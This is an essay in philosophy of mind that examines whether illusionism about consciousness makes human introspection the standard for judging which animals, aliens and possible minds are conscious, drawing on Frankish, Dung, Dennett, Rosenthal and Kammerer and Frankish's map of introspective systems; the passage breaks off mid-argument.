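# The anthropocentrism objection to human introspection as the standard of consciousness

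## Illusionism and the question of which beings are conscious

Illusionists about consciousness hold that human experience only seems to have private, felt qualities, because people's awareness of their own minds misleads them. Some illusionists add that another being is conscious to the degree that it misleads itself in the same way. The anthropocentrism objection is that this makes human psychology the standard for consciousness in all beings.

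Suppose the members of an alien species closely monitor their own mental states. They can report what they perceive, how badly a wound disturbs their plans and which of their memories they distrust. But they represent all this as changing quantities, much as an engineer reads gauges, and they have never been inclined to think that their states have an inexpressible inner feel. By the standard just described, they are barely conscious, although they may know their own minds better than any human does. The objectors say the standard shows only that these aliens differ from humans.

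### What it is like

Phenomenal consciousness is the supposed felt quality of experience, and the usual way of describing it comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) proposed that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Most bats find their way by sonar. They send out rapid shrieks, and their brains match these with the echoes to work out the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things. A human who learns all of this and imagines hanging upside down in an attic all day still knows only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does, and not what it is like for the bat.

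Phenomenal consciousness differs from access consciousness. A state is access conscious if its information is available to the whole system for reasoning, report and guiding action. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a study of how one might assess AI systems for consciousness. They allow that some AI systems may already have a degree of access consciousness. Whether such a system has any subjective experience is a separate question.

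Phenomenal consciousness is hard to fit into physicalism, the view that everything real is physical. Nagel argued that science usually gets closer to the nature of a thing by setting aside how it appears to one kind of observer. A Martian without sight could still come to understand lightning, because there is more to lightning than how it looks. But an account of experience has to explain how things appear to the subject, so a description that leaves this out seems to move away from its target. Nagel thought that describing what an experience does would not help either, since a robot that felt nothing might fit the same description. He concluded that nobody yet has any idea how physicalism could be true, not that it is false. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the difficulty of explaining why any physical process should feel like anything "the hard problem."

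### The two claims

The philosopher Keith Frankish, who coined the term "illusionism", introduces the view in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) through a comparison with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If someone appeared to have this power, we could accept it and rewrite physics, or accept it and look for a known force behind it, such as electromagnetism. We could also suspect a trick and try to find out how the performer does it. Frankish sorts theories of consciousness the same way. Radical realists think that felt qualities are real and that science needs new foundations to accommodate them. Conservative realists agree that they are real but think that ordinary science can explain them. Illusionists suspect that felt qualities are an illusion and try to explain how the illusion arises.

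The philosopher Leonard Dung reduces the view to two claims. According to Dung (2022), in *Does illusionism imply skepticism of animal consciousness?*, an illusionist holds that

1. phenomenal properties do not exist, and
2. people seem to be phenomenally conscious because they are subject to an introspective illusion.

Introspection here means a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a form it can use to guide its behaviour. What Frankish calls weak illusionism holds that felt qualities are real and that introspection is wrong only about some of their features, for instance in presenting them as private or impossible to describe. The objection concerns strong illusionism, which is what "illusionism" without qualification usually means.

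One argument for illusionism is that neuroscience can presumably explain in full why people say and believe that they have inexpressible feels, without appealing to anything non-physical. If the feels are non-physical, they play no part in this explanation, so the belief is no evidence for them. This works well against radical realists, but a conservative realist can answer that the feels are physical and do cause the belief. Frankish responds by asking what remains of a "feel" once the conservative has taken away its privacy, simplicity and indescribability, and he doubts that anything does.

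Another of his reasons for caution is that scientists should be slow to overturn physics, especially when the pressure to do so comes from "a parochial, anthropocentric source, such as introspection". So an illusionist was already complaining in 2016 about giving human introspection too much authority. Proponents of the anthropocentrism objection make the same complaint against illusionists who let human introspection settle which other beings are conscious.

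### What illusionists deny about pain

Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, distinguishes two senses of "pain". In the functional sense, pain is a very complex reaction to harm that seizes attention, breaks up thought, makes the heart race, and brings fear and an overwhelming desire for relief. In the phenomenal sense, it is a subjective awfulness that the sufferer knows directly and that is distinct from all of those reactions. Illusionists accept that pain exists in the functional sense but deny that there is any further awfulness. They say people believe in it because introspection gives them only a simplified picture of their reactions.

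Critics think this concedes far too much. The philosopher Galen Strawson, whom Frankish quotes, says that if illusionists are right then "no one has ever really caused anyone any pain". Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, describes strong illusionism as the view that "we are not conscious at all". Frankish replies that when Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction, he was not denying that people had seizures. He and his opponents could point to the same patients and disagree about what was wrong with them. Similarly, Frankish says, a punch on the nose puts him in a state he dislikes very much, and illusionists and their critics can agree to call that state pain and then argue about its nature.

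The comparison gives illusionists and realists a common subject, but it does not show that the illusionist's account of the punched nose is complete, which Strawson disputes. Frankish uses "consciousness" on its own in a neutral sense, for whatever state people are in when they see, hurt or taste, and leaves open whether that state has phenomenal properties. In this sense, illusionists and realists agree that humans are conscious.

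### Two meanings of "seems"

A common complaint is that illusionism refutes itself. Critics argue that an oasis can seem to be there when it isn't, but that if I seem to be in agony, then I am in agony, because there is nothing more to a feeling than how it seems. The philosopher John Searle made roughly this argument.

Dung answers by distinguishing two meanings of "it seems." The phrase can report a felt appearance, as when a stick half under water looks bent even to somebody who knows it is straight. It can also report a belief, as when it seems to an accountant that a company is in trouble, which need not involve any particular look or feel. Illusionists mean that people falsely believe their experiences have a felt character, and holding a false belief involves no contradiction. They would contradict themselves if they meant that people have a felt appearance of felt appearances.

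The word "belief" needs care because illusionists do not believe, on reflection, that phenomenal properties exist. Frankish compares the case with visual illusions, which persist after the viewer has learned the truth. Introspection continues to represent experience as having a feel, and everyone, including illusionists, remains strongly disposed to judge that it does. Dung also mentions the philosopher David Rosenthal's worry that most people have never encountered the concept of phenomenal consciousness. If only philosophers are subject to the illusion, it may come more from their theories than from introspection. Dung sets this worry aside, but it matters for anyone who wants to use the illusion to test for consciousness in other beings.

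An opponent can still object that a representation of an experience as having a greenish feel must itself have a greenish feel. Frankish disagrees. He argues that a representation's content depends on its causes and its role in the mind, so it no more needs a greenish feel than a written description of a meadow needs green ink. He admits that illusionists need to give a detailed account of how introspective representations get their content. He calls the wider task of explaining the appearance of phenomenal consciousness the illusion problem, which nobody has solved.

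A realist may also say that people know their feelings directly, without representing them, and so cannot be wrong about them. Frankish answers that such direct knowledge could have little effect, because a person has to represent a feeling to think about it, remember it or mention it to somebody else, and representations can be wrong.

So the charge of contradiction fails, but illusionism remains hard to believe. In *Not Disillusioned*, a reply to his commentators, Frankish (2016) discusses an observation by François Kammerer, another illusionist. Kammerer observes that people can easily imagine that things are not as they appear in most illusions, but have trouble even making sense of this idea when the illusion is phenomenal consciousness. He thinks that this sets the illusion of phenomenal consciousness apart from all others, and that a theory of it has to explain the difference.

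### What introspection gets wrong

If there are no phenomenal properties, introspection must be responding to something else. Frankish calls this a quasi-phenomenal property, meaning a physical property, possibly a very complicated one, that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. For example, quasi-phenomenal redness is whatever physical property of a person's visual state typically triggers the introspective report of a reddish feel, though the property itself is not reddish.

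Most states with such properties are first-order states, which are perceptions, emotions and other states directed at the world or the body. Examples include seeing a red postbox and a dog's fear of thunder. A person who notices that she is seeing red has a second state, directed at the first, and illusionists hold that the mistake arises with this second state.

Frankish uses the Penrose triangle, a drawn figure that looks solid but could not exist in three dimensions, to explain how a concept could track a property while badly misrepresenting it. The psychologist Richard Gregory devised an ungainly real object that looks exactly like a Penrose triangle from one angle. The best way to sort objects that create this illusion from similar ones that do not would be to look at each and see whether the impossible triangle appears. The objects that pass might have nothing else in common. Frankish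 suggests that quasi-phenomenal properties may likewise be a mixed collection, united only by triggering the same response.

This response is a human one. An observer with a different visual system might see no triangle in Gregory's object, and so have no reason to group it with the others. Likewise, a being whose introspection worked on different principles might have no use for the category of quasi-phenomenal properties. The account therefore depends on human responses before anyone has proposed a standard of consciousness.

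A being might still qualify as conscious without introspecting. Dung points out that an animal might have the properties that human introspection misrepresents but have no introspection of its own. For example, a dog's fear could be the right kind of state even if the dog never represents itself as afraid. He acknowledges that others may consider introspection necessary, and says that the relationship between introspection and consciousness deserves further study.

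### The question restated

Which beings are conscious? Dung calls this the distribution question, and researchers have given it very different answers, from humans alone to every particle of matter. Taken literally, as a question about phenomenal consciousness, it has a short answer if illusionism is true: none, humans included. (Dung adds that this covers only the world as it is. Whether somebody could one day build a being with real phenomenal properties would still be open.)

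That answer doesn't help people who study animals. It puts a person smelling coffee in the same class as a trout and a teaspoon, though the person obviously differs from the teaspoon in some way, however we should describe the difference. Dung therefore separates the question of which beings have phenomenal properties (the p-distribution question) from the question of which have quasi-phenomenal experiences (the q-distribution question). Researchers should investigate the first if realists are right and the second if illusionists are right. Under illusionism, only answers to the second can help test scientific theories of consciousness and help people decide how to treat other creatures, which is why people asked about animal consciousness in the first place. Dung's case for the ethical use rests on an argument about what makes experiences valuable. Dung regards the objection that "the distribution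 question" simply means the first question as a dispute about a label, since the second will need an answer whatever it is called.

Illusionism does not supply that answer. A person can accept both of its claims and think that insects are conscious, or that only humans are. The restated question is also less clear-cut than the original. A realist normally supposes that there is one property to look for, and Frankish thinks that a realist must also draw a sharp line between the beings that have it and those that do not. For an illusionist, quasi-phenomenal properties may instead be a loose collection of perceptual, emotional, motivational and attentional features. An animal could have some of them and lack others, or have them in simple forms. Dung leaves open whether a single mechanism underlies them all. If none does, somebody has to decide which features count and how much.

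The standard that the objectors attack is one such decision. It ties consciousness to having the illusion and uses the human illusion as the measure. Not all illusionists accept this standard. According to *Frankish's Illusionism*, a Closer To Truth summary that Frankish verified in September 2025, he holds that introspection is not necessary for consciousness and that many creatures with little or no introspection have conscious experiences.

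### Why realists do not face the objection in this form

Realists rely on human cases too. Chandaria and colleagues note that scientists developed nearly all current theories of consciousness by studying humans and other mammals, so anyone applying them to other beings must first decide which human features are essential to consciousness and which are accidental. Following the philosopher Henry Shevlin, they call this the Specificity Problem. A realist who decides wrongly may dismiss a conscious octopus or machine for lacking something that only mammals need to be conscious.

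For the realist, however, this would be a mistake about a fact that does not depend on humans. Nagel imagines Martians who cannot conceive of human experience and conclude that there is nothing in particular that it is like to be human. Humans know that these Martians would be wrong. By the same reasoning, he says, humans have no right to dismiss the thought that bats and Martians have experiences as rich in detail as human ones, even if no human could ever describe them. Likeness to humans is at most evidence that a being is conscious, and never what its consciousness consists in. This holds even for a realist who identifies consciousness with some feature of the brain, since humans would then just be the beings in which scientists happened to find that feature first.

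This independence creates a problem for realists. Frankish argues that if the facts about experience are accessible only to the being that has it, then behaviour and brain activity are mere signs of something hidden, and no experiment can show which signs to trust. Illusionists avoid this problem because they hold that the functional facts are the only facts about consciousness, and investigators can in principle discover all of them. But it then matters a great deal which functional facts they choose. A realist who meets the alien with its gauges may wrongly doubt that it feels anything. Illusionists who define consciousness as likeness to the human illusion cannot be wrong in that way once they have measured the likeness, because their definition leaves no further fact about the alien's consciousness to miss.

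## How human introspection becomes the standard

We can call the standard that the objectors attack the resemblance standard, since it measures consciousness by likeness to the human illusion. Illusionism does not entail this standard, but an illusionist can reach it through the following argument:

1. No being has phenomenal properties, so there is no fact about which beings have them left to discover.
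2. What sets humans apart, where consciousness is concerned, is that they misrepresent their own mental states as having phenomenal properties.
3. "Conscious" should therefore apply to other beings insofar as they resemble humans in this respect.
4. Resemblance comes in degrees, so consciousness does too.

### Which steps an illusionist has to accept

An illusionist has to accept the opening claim, which only restates the denial of phenomenal properties, but can choose whether to accept that the illusion is what sets humans apart. According to illusionists, humans do have the illusion, but they also see, hurt, remember and want things, and a teaspoon does none of this either. Choosing the illusion is attractive because people who argued about consciousness were mostly arguing about felt qualities, and if there are none, the illusion of them is the nearest thing left. Still, people who show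 that something is an illusion do not usually redefine its name to refer to the illusion.

Extending the word "conscious" to other beings by resemblance is also optional, because an illusionist could stop asking which animals are conscious. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor Keith Frankish, January 24, 2017* (2017), Frankish suggested to Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation, that it might be more useful to ask what fish can do and what they prefer than to ask whether they "feel pain".

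An illusionist who wants to compare other beings with humans needs to know what the human illusion consists of. Frankish told Muehlhauser that the likely distribution of consciousness depends "almost entirely" on this. Accounts of the illusion differ. *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano 2024) traces it to a simplified model that the brain makes of its own attention. Frankish suspects that it has sensory, emotional, evaluative, cognitive and cultural components, some ancient and some distinctively human.

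If he is right, resemblance comes in degrees, but not on a single scale. It is unclear whether a creature with all the emotional components and none of the cognitive ones would be more or less conscious than one with the reverse.

Degrees of resemblance are also different from fuzzy boundaries. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) assumes that illusionism is true and that no sharp line separates beings with some experience from beings with none, or conscious from unconscious processes within one being. He expects consciousness to turn out like life, and explains this with two imaginary peoples, one that holds water sacred and one that holds life sacred. When chemists discover that water is H2O, the water-lovers can go on much as before. The life-lovers have a harder time deciding what counts as sacred, because biologists find that life is a collection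 of processes, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction, that do not always occur together. Some crystals grow and reproduce, and viruses are hard to classify.

However, a concept's fuzzy boundary does not imply that things fit the concept better the more they resemble humans. A virus may be a borderline case of life, but an oak is as alive as a person despite being very different from one. An illusionist can therefore accept everything Muehlhauser says about fuzziness and still reject the resemblance standard.

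Illusionists who want to keep using the word "conscious" have at least three rules to choose from:

- A being is conscious if it has an introspective illusion like ours.
- A being is conscious if it has the kinds of states that our illusion is about.
- A being is conscious if it would have the illusion once somebody added a suitable introspective system.

The anthropocentrism objection applies mainly to the rule that a system must have an illusion like ours to count as conscious. If likeness is a matter of degree, this rule becomes the resemblance standard.

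### Dennett on animals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was the most prominent defender of illusionism, and he was sceptical about animal consciousness. In *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, Rosenthal (2025) separates Dennett's method from his conclusion. The method is to work out a theory of human consciousness, then see which of its features apply to which animals. According to Rosenthal, Dennett's own theory led him to conclude that nonhuman animals are likely never in conscious mental states. The same method could instead lead to the conclusion that many more animals are conscious, if the important feature of human consciousness turned out to be common among them.

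Dennett's theory starts from puzzles about timing. Suppose you see a long-haired woman without glasses, and a memory of a different woman, with short hair and glasses, immediately contaminates what you see. You end up experiencing a short-haired woman with glasses. Dennett held that no fact settles whether you were briefly conscious of the long hair before the memory replaced it, or whether the memory interfered before you were conscious of anything. In his view, nothing about consciousness goes beyond the effects that mental contents have on later action, memory and report. Until a content has such effects, it is only one of several competing "drafts", which he did not count as mental states. He also denied that people could be conscious of a stimulus without believing that they were.

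Animals cannot give verbal reports. A monkey can learn to press a button when it sees something, but only after long training with rewards, so the press might be a conditioned response to a state that is not conscious. According to Rosenthal, Dennett concluded that animals' perceptual states lack the effects that consciousness requires, and so remain drafts.

Dennett required certain effects, chiefly report and belief, which is different from the resemblance standard. A being can report what it perceives without any mistaken idea of private feels. The aliens who read their own minds like gauges do this all the time, so they would seem to pass. Rosenthal's "likely never" may also be firmer than Dennett's own position. In a 1995 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Dennett compares asking whether all mammals are probably conscious with asking whether any birds are wise or reptiles have "gumption".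 This sounds more like impatience with the question than a negative answer.

Rosenthal accepts Dennett's rule of method but argues that Dennett's theory confuses the means of detecting consciousness with consciousness itself. Most conscious states do not affect behaviour, and most are too fleeting to affect memory. A report is good evidence that a state is conscious because it expresses the speaker's awareness of being in that state. On Rosenthal's higher-order-thought theory, this awareness makes the state conscious, whether or not anyone expresses it. Dennett also refuses to count drafts as mental. Rosenthal argues that this conflicts with Dennett's practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, since people often act on desires they sincerely deny having. Dennett acknowledged this conflict.

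Rosenthal thinks that many animals can have the required thoughts about their own states. An animal has to learn which sights go with which sounds and touches, and he argues that it can do this only by representing its own sensations. A critic could reply that the animal merely learns that things which look a certain way also sound a certain way. Rosenthal answers that the animal has no access to those things apart from its sensations. But that doesn't seem to show that it must represent its sensations, since a person sees everything through her eyes without having to represent her eyes.

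His other evidence is an experiment that Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published in 1995. They tested three macaques in which surgery had destroyed the left primary visual cortex, causing blindsight in the right half of the visual field. Human patients with blindsight deny seeing a stimulus but guess its properties well when pressed. The monkeys had to touch the place on a screen where a stimulus had appeared, and in some trials they could instead touch a spot that meant "no stimulus". When the stimulus was in the blind half, they touched the "no stimulus" spot whenever that option was available, but often touched the right place when it was not. They never touched the "no stimulus" spot when the stimulus was in the intact half.

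Rosenthal infers that the monkeys saw consciously in the intact half. He says that Dennett's worry about training does not apply, because the experimenters were testing for *unconscious* seeing and did not find it in the intact half. This inference assumes that the test catches all unconscious seeing, which an opponent could reject. Even if Rosenthal is right, a monkey can distinguish seeing something from seeing nothing without taking its seeing to have an indescribable feel. The monkeys might therefore have conscious vision by his theory and still score poorly on the resemblance standard.

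### Humphrey, Muehlhauser and Frankish

Three other writers accept parts of the argument for the resemblance standard, though none of them states the standard as a whole.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks the illusion itself has an important function. As Frankish reports the theory, animals' evaluative responses to stimuli became internal and began to interact with incoming sensory signals, forming complex feedback loops. When the brain monitors these loops, they seem to have otherworldly properties. Humphrey calls this a magic show and argues that it gives creatures a new interest in their own existence and engages them more deeply with their surroundings. This helped them survive and reproduce, so natural selection refined the illusion. In humans it also produces belief in an immaterial soul. Humphrey treats this belief as a human addition, so he seems to think that a creature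 can have the illusion without sharing human ideas about it. In later work he counts mammals and birds as conscious.

Muehlhauser comes close to the resemblance standard when he discusses morality. He recalls twisting an ankle as a teenager while absorbed in a game and noticing nothing until the play ended about five seconds later, when he suddenly felt the pain. He hopes fish feel nothing like that pain, but if an injured fish goes through only what he did during the first five seconds, he is not sure he cares. He has a hunch that the processes behind the core human illusions make the difference. Without them, he suggests, all of a person's pain might be like the unnoticed injury.

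Muehlhauser warns that the hunch could easily be wrong. He also considers a case against it, in which a brain like his has much better introspective access to its own workings and so finds its experiences less mysterious and easier to describe. He thinks such a being, which has much in common with the aliens and their gauges, might have an *especially* strong moral claim on others.

Muehlhauser doubts that illusionism implies much about which animals are conscious. He defines consciousness through examples such as sensory experiences, vivid emotions and dreams, without mentioning the illusion. He concludes that mammals, birds and fishes are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be. One of his considerations is how closely an animal's brain resembles a human one. He rates the resemblance as high for chimpanzees, low for rainbow trout and very low for crabs and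 fruit flies, and he uses it as evidence of consciousness, much as a realist would.

Frankish's 2016 paper makes a claim about human introspection that could easily be mistaken for the resemblance standard. Frankish is answering the charge that illusionism turns people into zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly as humans do but have no inner life. He replies that the kind of inner life humans have consists in a form of introspective self-awareness that creates the illusion of a rich phenomenology. He does not offer this as a test for other beings. He adds that experiences are "like something" for a creature if the creature represents them to itself. In this sense of "like something", introspection is necessary, but it doesn't have to be the human kind, so the aliens would again qualify.

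Frankish does not hold the resemblance standard, because he does not think consciousness requires introspection. According to *Keith Frankish*, PRISM's summary of his views on conscious AI, he thinks many animals probably have conscious experiences even though they do not conceive of their states as private inner properties.

### An adult, an infant, a dog and an octopus

The resemblance standard takes the adult human illusion as its measure, but it has trouble even with adult humans, because they do not introspect all the time. Muehlhauser was plausibly not conscious of his ankle injury during the five seconds when he did not notice it. But he presumably saw the ball very clearly in that time, without considering what seeing it was like. If people are conscious of something only while they misrepresent their experience of it, then a player absorbed in a game is not conscious of the ball,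 and a listener absorbed in music is not conscious of the music.

In SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Susan Blackmore's illusionism* (2022), a commentator raises a similar worry about the psychologist Susan Blackmore. On the commentator's reading, Blackmore equates consciousness with introspection, which makes consciousness very sparse. The commentator finds a stream of consciousness much easier to establish, in animals as well as humans, if consciousness is equated with deliberate attention instead.

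A defender of the resemblance standard could say that introspection runs all the time without effort, so the absorbed player has the illusion throughout. Frankish leaves open whether the brain continually monitors its sensory states or is merely able to. If it is merely able to, the defender could count a state as conscious when the person *would* misrepresent it on turning attention to it. The player's state would then count as conscious, but the illusion would no longer have to occur. It is then hard to say why a dog that watches the same ball just as intently should count for less because it lacks an ability that the player isn't using.

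The two defences imply different conclusions about people with auto-activation deficit, a condition that can follow a stroke. Muehlhauser describes a 61-year-old clerk who could walk, play cards and answer questions while someone kept prompting him, but stopped when the prompting did. Asked about his private thoughts, he said "I think of nothing". If the illusion has to be occurring, he may have been conscious mainly when somebody asked him a question, whereas if the ability is enough, he was conscious all day.

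Infants pose a more serious problem. A newborn screams when a nurse pricks its heel, but it presumably has no notion that its pain is private or impossible to describe. How low it scores depends on where the illusion comes from. Frankish mentions that people might be born with the general concept of a phenomenal property, work it out for themselves, or acquire it from their culture. If the concept is innate, infants may have something like the adult illusion quite early, but if it comes from culture, infants lack it, and so might adults in a society that never developed it.

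The resemblance standard treats consciousness as a matter of degree, which helps a little. It does not need a single moment in the development of a fetus or infant when experience begins, and Muehlhauser finds such a moment unlikely. But consciousness that develops gradually may still be near zero in the newborn with the pricked heel. Even Rosenthal, who also makes consciousness depend on awareness of one's own states, allows that infants have conscious sensations. He argues that they have no conscious thoughts before they can speak, because children become aware of their thoughts by learning to talk about them. The resemblance standard favours reflective adults over other humans, so the word "anthropocentric", if anything, understates its bias.

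A dog's score depends on how one weighs the components of the illusion. A dog that is afraid of thunder probably shares many of the older sensory and emotional components with humans. If these count for a lot, the dog may be moderately conscious, perhaps more so than the newborn. If the illusion consists mainly in judging that experience has an indescribable feel, the dog scores close to zero, no matter how frightened it is.

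An octopus would probably score lowest. Its last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago, and much of its nervous system is in its arms. If it keeps track of its own states, it may do so in ways that have little in common with human introspection, and every such difference lowers its score, even one that would make its self-model more accurate than a human's. An octopus that represented all of its states correctly would have no introspective illusion, so by the resemblance standard it would not be conscious.

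## The charge that the standard mistakes difference for deficiency

By the resemblance standard, such an octopus would score zero for being right about itself, while a human who was wrong about the nature of every experience would get full marks. People who think the standard has gone wrong here can argue as follows:

1. A being can have a rich self-model that is very unlike the human one.
2. The resemblance standard measures how closely a being's introspective illusion resembles the human illusion, not how rich its self-model is.
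3. It therefore ranks some beings with rich self-models as barely conscious.
4. Nothing supports this ranking except that humans are the ones doing the judging.
5. So the standard mistakes a difference from humans for a deficiency.

The argument works only if "rich" means something other than "like ours". We can call a self-model rich if it distinguishes many states, represents them accurately and helps the being control what it does. A being might do well in one of these respects and badly in another, but one that does well in all of them is enough for the argument. That being doesn't have to exist, because the resemblance standard is an account of what consciousness is and so has to give sensible results for merely possible beings. Someone who used the standard only as a rule of thumb for Earth's animals could ignore such beings.

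Almost by definition, the standard measures how closely a being's self-model resembles a human one, rather than how rich it is. A defender could point out that human self-models are fairly rich, so a being can resemble humans by having a rich one. But a score for likeness is highest at the human level, so a being that knew its own mind better than humans know theirs would score lower for being different.

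A low rank is a deficiency only if the scale measures something worth having. A horse is not deficient for being unlike a giraffe. A defender of the standard could therefore say that "conscious" is just a label for a certain human trait, and that an alien without it is not deficient. But illusionists who still ask which beings are conscious usually do so because they expect the answer to matter.

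The objection depends mostly on the claim that nothing else supports the ranking. This is also the hardest claim to establish, because a defender needs to find only one good reason for the ranking to refute it. In practice, the objectors can only ask for a reason and argue against the candidates.

### Ways to build a self-model

Unfamiliar kinds of introspection are much harder to think of than senses that humans lack, such as snakes' infrared vision or the magnetic sense of pigeons and sharks. People may therefore assume that the familiar kind of introspection is the only one possible. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, try to correct this by mapping the possibilities. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Studying introspection in animals and AIs*, agree that the study of introspection has been "predominantly human-centric". Kammerer and Frankish, who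 are both illusionists, map introspection rather than consciousness. They do not say which of the beings on their map are conscious, so they provide material for the objection without making it.

They count any process as introspection if it represents a system's own current mental states in a form the system can use to control its current behaviour. A person who notices a strong temptation to start an argument and leaves the room has introspected in this sense. The system does not have to represent its states *as* mental. It might tell two emotions apart but represent them merely as this type and that type.

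Kammerer and Frankish leave privacy, the first-person perspective and people's authority about their own minds out of their definition of introspection, because including them might carry human biases over to every other case. The definition still excludes some kinds of self-knowledge. By their definition, a scientist who works out her mental states from brain scans is not introspecting, since with present technology she could not normally use the results to guide what she is doing at the time.

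To map the possibilities, they imagine an engineer who starts with a "minimal mind". It has senses, a body, perceptions, beliefs and desires, and it lives among similar minds, but it cannot introspect. To install a device that lets it introspect, the engineer must make at least three choices, each a matter of degree.

The device can read the mind's states directly or indirectly. A mercury thermometer responds directly to the temperature, whereas a phone's weather app gets its figure through a long series of steps. The device's output can be nonconceptual, like a sensation, or conceptual, like a belief that the mind can combine with other beliefs in reasoning. The device can also be inflexible or flexible, depending on how much the rest of the mind can change how it works. People easily learn the social norms of another culture, but many visual illusions persist however much the viewer knows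 about them.

These choices define a three-dimensional space with some very strange regions. Kammerer and Frankish describe a creature that cannot detect its emotions directly, but has an unconscious system in its brain that monitors its behaviour. When its voice rises, its gestures quicken and others look frightened, the system makes it see the colour red, and the creature learns that it is angry. Signs of sadness make it see blue. This introspection is highly indirect and nonconceptual, and none of the theories of human introspection that they consider falls in that region.

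Two devices of the same type can represent different things. A device's introspective repertoire, as Kammerer and Frankish call it, is the set of distinctions and descriptions it can apply. One device might separate emotions from moods, while another groups them together or describes moods as a kind of perception. Some possible repertoires include information that human introspection never provides. A creature might sense how much energy each of its mental states is using, or when it acquired each of its beliefs, much as a computer records when its files were last changed.

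A mind can also have several devices, which may or may not work together. At one extreme is a single device with a small repertoire, and at the other are many uncoordinated devices with very different ones. Kammerer and Frankish write a possible form of introspection as

u{DᵢRⱼ, Dᵢ′Rⱼ′, ...}

where each D is a device, each R is the repertoire that goes with it, and u measures the unity among the devices. The aliens who read their minds like gauges might have only one pair inside the brackets, a direct device with a repertoire of quantities. If human introspection is as disunified as some theorists believe, the human formula has many pairs and a low u.

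Sometimes it may even be unclear whose introspection the formula describes. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, a commentary on the map, takes an example from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, in which something between a single mind and a communicating group is spread over many bodies. When one part learns what another is thinking, it may be unclear whether this is introspection or conversation. Comparing its self-model with a human's would first require deciding how many self-models it has.

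The map also raises a problem for the resemblance standard that doesn't depend on aliens. The standard measures distance from the human position, and nobody knows where that is. Some theorists think that humans monitor their own states directly through an inner sense. Others think that people work out their own beliefs by looking at the world, or that they interpret their own behaviour much as they interpret other people's. Kammerer and Frankish place these theories far apart on the map.

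Even a precise theory of introspection can be hard to classify as direct or indirect. In *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, Dołęga considers a model that treats introspection as signal detection. An experience produces an internal response, which varies because of noise, and the person judges from the response what the experience was. Dołęga finds that the model counts as direct if one concentrates on the response and as indirect if one concentrates on the judgement. A being's distance from humans could therefore depend on how a theorist chose to describe its introspection.

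These difficulties do little to weaken the claim that self-models can be rich and unlike ours, because most of the map lies away from the human position, wherever that is. A bigger problem is that a region of the map may contain no workable minds. Kammerer and Frankish call a region interesting if its forms of introspection would efficiently help a creature control its behaviour, and they leave it to future research to find out which regions are. They have shown that very different self-models are conceivable, but not yet that the most exotic ones would be useful.

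### The phenomenalist, the neuralist and the controller

Kammerer and Frankish sketch three creatures whose repertoires differ radically from the human one.

A *phenomenalist* represents all its introspected states as phenomenal. Each is a simple quality, as different from the others as a reddish feel is from a greenish one, and the creature can introspect only that it is in state X or state Y. It may learn from experience, but not from introspection, that X tends to follow Y or to occur near dogs.

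A *neuralist* represents its states in neuroscientific terms. Where a human would notice feeling cheerful, it might notice its dopamine levels and the firing rates in particular pathways. The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Churchland, who thought that humans could learn to introspect this way.

A *controller* represents its states only as abilities to affect the world. A human might recall the PIN of her credit card, but a controller notices only that it can pay. When an aggressive stranger threatens it, it notices that it can no longer walk straight or talk back, though it can still run away. It does not notice that it is afraid.

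To compare repertoires, Kammerer and Frankish use five features that people commonly attribute to human introspection:

- **Direction of fit:** distinguishing states that represent how things are, such as beliefs, from states that represent how things are to be made, such as desires.
- **Perceptual or cognitive:** distinguishing seeing and feeling from thinking and supposing.
- **Relationality:** representing a state as a relation to something, as when one notices a noise.
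- **Intentionality:** representing a state as being about something that may not exist, as when one believes in a ghost.
- **Phenomenality:** representing a state as having a subjective feel.

Kammerer and Frankish's table records whether each creature describes its states in these terms, rightly or wrongly. They don't use it to rank the creatures, but as an illustration, we can turn it into a crude resemblance score by giving each creature one point for every feature it shares with humans.

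| Creature | Features shared with humans | Score out of 5 | Score if only phenomenality counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | All five | 5 | 1 |
| Phenomenalist | Phenomenality | 1 | 1 |
| Controller | Relationality | 1 | 0 |
| Neuralist | None | 0 | 0 |

The neuralist comes last, although its self-knowledge could be the most detailed of all. The definition of a neuralist doesn't specify how accurate or useful its descriptions are. It scores zero only because of how it describes its states. Kammerer and Frankish record separately which states a creature groups together, and they leave this open for the neuralist. A neuralist might tell beliefs from perceptions as reliably as any human but describe the difference in terms of brain circuits.

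Humans get full marks because the list consists of features people attribute to humans. If a neuralist wrote the list, it might choose dopamine levels, firing rates, energy use and the age of each belief, and humans would score zero.

A defender of the resemblance standard could object that the standard concerns likeness to the human *illusion*, so most of these features are irrelevant. The last column of the table, which counts only phenomenality, is closer to what the standard requires. In that column the neuralist still scores zero, the controller drops to zero, and the phenomenalist scores the same as humans. This is odd, because the phenomenalist learns almost nothing from introspection about what its states do or what they are about.

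The phenomenalist also raises the question of whether the standard should measure likeness to the human illusion or the amount of illusion. People usually take human introspection to represent sensations, perceptions and emotions as phenomenal, but they disagree about whether it represents thoughts that way. The phenomenalist represents everything as phenomenal. This makes it more conscious than a human if the standard measures the amount of illusion, but the extra illusion counts against it if the standard measures likeness.

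Churchland's proposal makes the problem more vivid because it concerns a human being. Suppose he was right, and a woman slowly trains herself to introspect as a neuralist does. She still winces, laughs and enjoys her dinner, and she understands her own moods better every year. By the resemblance standard, she becomes less conscious as the training succeeds. A defender of the standard might answer that she would never fully lose the illusion, just as many visual illusions never go away. That may be true of humans, but a creature that naturally introspected as a neuralist does would never have had the illusion.

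### Must all introspection be like ours?

The objection would fail at the outset if creatures such as neuralists and controllers were impossible. Kammerer and Frankish consider two arguments that would limit the possibilities without any need for experiments. One starts from phenomenality:

1. A system can introspect only if it has genuine mental states.
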